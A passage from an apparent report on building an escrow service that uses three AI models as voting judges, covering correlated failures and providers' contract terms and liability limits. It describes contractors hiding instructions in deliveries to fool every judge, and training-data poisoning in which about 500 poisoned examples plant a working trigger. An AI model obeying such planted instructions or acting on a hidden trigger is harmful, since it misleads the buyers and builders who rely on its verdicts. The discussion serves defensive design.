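Requiring all three votes barely helps when the same cause can affect all of them, and it makes honest contractors wait more often. A builder gains more by looking for shared causes, which can arise at several points.

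The most obvious source of shared mistakes is the delivery. All three models read the same text, so a hidden instruction that fools one may fool the others, and a contractor can test it on all three beforehand. An ambiguous contract or a leading question from the escrow program could also push every model towards the same mistake.

The three models may also be less independent than they appear. A gateway that carries all three requests controls all three votes. Two companies may sell versions of the same open model, as Bruckner's fingerprinting suggested for Writer's Palmyra X5. Models from different developers may have learned from the same poisoned web pages or from another model's answers. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough for the trigger to start working. Ruan and Zhang similarly worry that the two companies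 supplying AgentCity's anomaly detector might share training data or computing infrastructure.

A builder can test for shared mistakes by giving all three models 1,000 deliveries with known flaws. If each model independently approved 1% of them, two or more models would approve the same bad delivery about 0.3 times on average. With the shared cause, this would happen about five times. But the test would miss a secret trigger, because it finds only causes that show up in ordinary deliveries.

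Voting also lets three companies read code that the contractor hasn't been paid for. The builder could reduce this exposure by using one hosted model and running two open ones inside attested hardware, though the open models may judge less well.

### What providers promise in writing

A contract can't prevent a false verdict, but it can make one expensive for the provider. In its standard services agreement for businesses from May 2025, OpenAI promises to notify customers if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". A customer then has five business days to give thirty days' notice of termination. A new hidden prompt that made verdicts slightly more lenient would probably not count as such a reduction.

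OpenAI also promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. The documentation lists dated model versions, so a customer could argue that serving a different model breaks this promise. The agreement requires the customer to make that argument in arbitration, and an explicit clause would be more useful. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, contain no promise about which model handles a request. For OpenAI's own agent features, they make the user responsible for the agent's actions and for suitable oversight.

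The May 2025 agreement limits OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An escrow service that spends 200 dollars a month on the API could therefore recover at most 2,400 dollars for an honest mistake that cost a buyer 100,000 dollars. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026. Its *OpenAI Business Terms* page shows that the five-day window was still there in August, but a builder should check the current limit on liability.

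Anthropic's terms also leave most of the risk with the customer. ConductAtlas quotes commercial terms in which Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension of the service. A suspension could leave escrow money stuck. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability at $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

The condition that Stephenson and colleagues derived for dishonest TEE operators roughly shows how much these limits matter. If a customer can prove that the wrong model answered but not that anyone intended it, the penalty may be only $2,400. The chance of getting caught would then have to be about 98% to protect $100,000. With a penalty of $1 million, a 9% chance would be enough. A large provider would also lose reputation, so its real penalty is much higher than the contractual one.

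A customer with enough bargaining power should ask for these terms:

- The provider names the exact model version and number format, and gives notice before it changes the weights, hidden prompts or filters.
- It keeps records of which configuration answered each request, and an independent auditor may inspect them.
- Its liability for serving the wrong configuration covers the value of the decisions at stake, whether or not the customer can prove intent.

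Existing audits don't fill this gap. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer can request a copy of OpenAI's latest independent audit once a year, but those audits evaluate security policies and controls. The customer would have to ask whether the auditor also checked which weights the servers load.

The buyer and the contractor have no contract with the provider, because the builder is the provider's customer. Their claim is against the builder, which may be a small company without 100,000 dollars. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest deposits or insurance for losses like this, and automatic refunds when records can establish that something failed. The builder could lock up a deposit that goes to the buyer if an agreed auditor reruns the request and signs a statement that the promised model would have answered HOLD. A rerun would not expose a hidden trigger, however.
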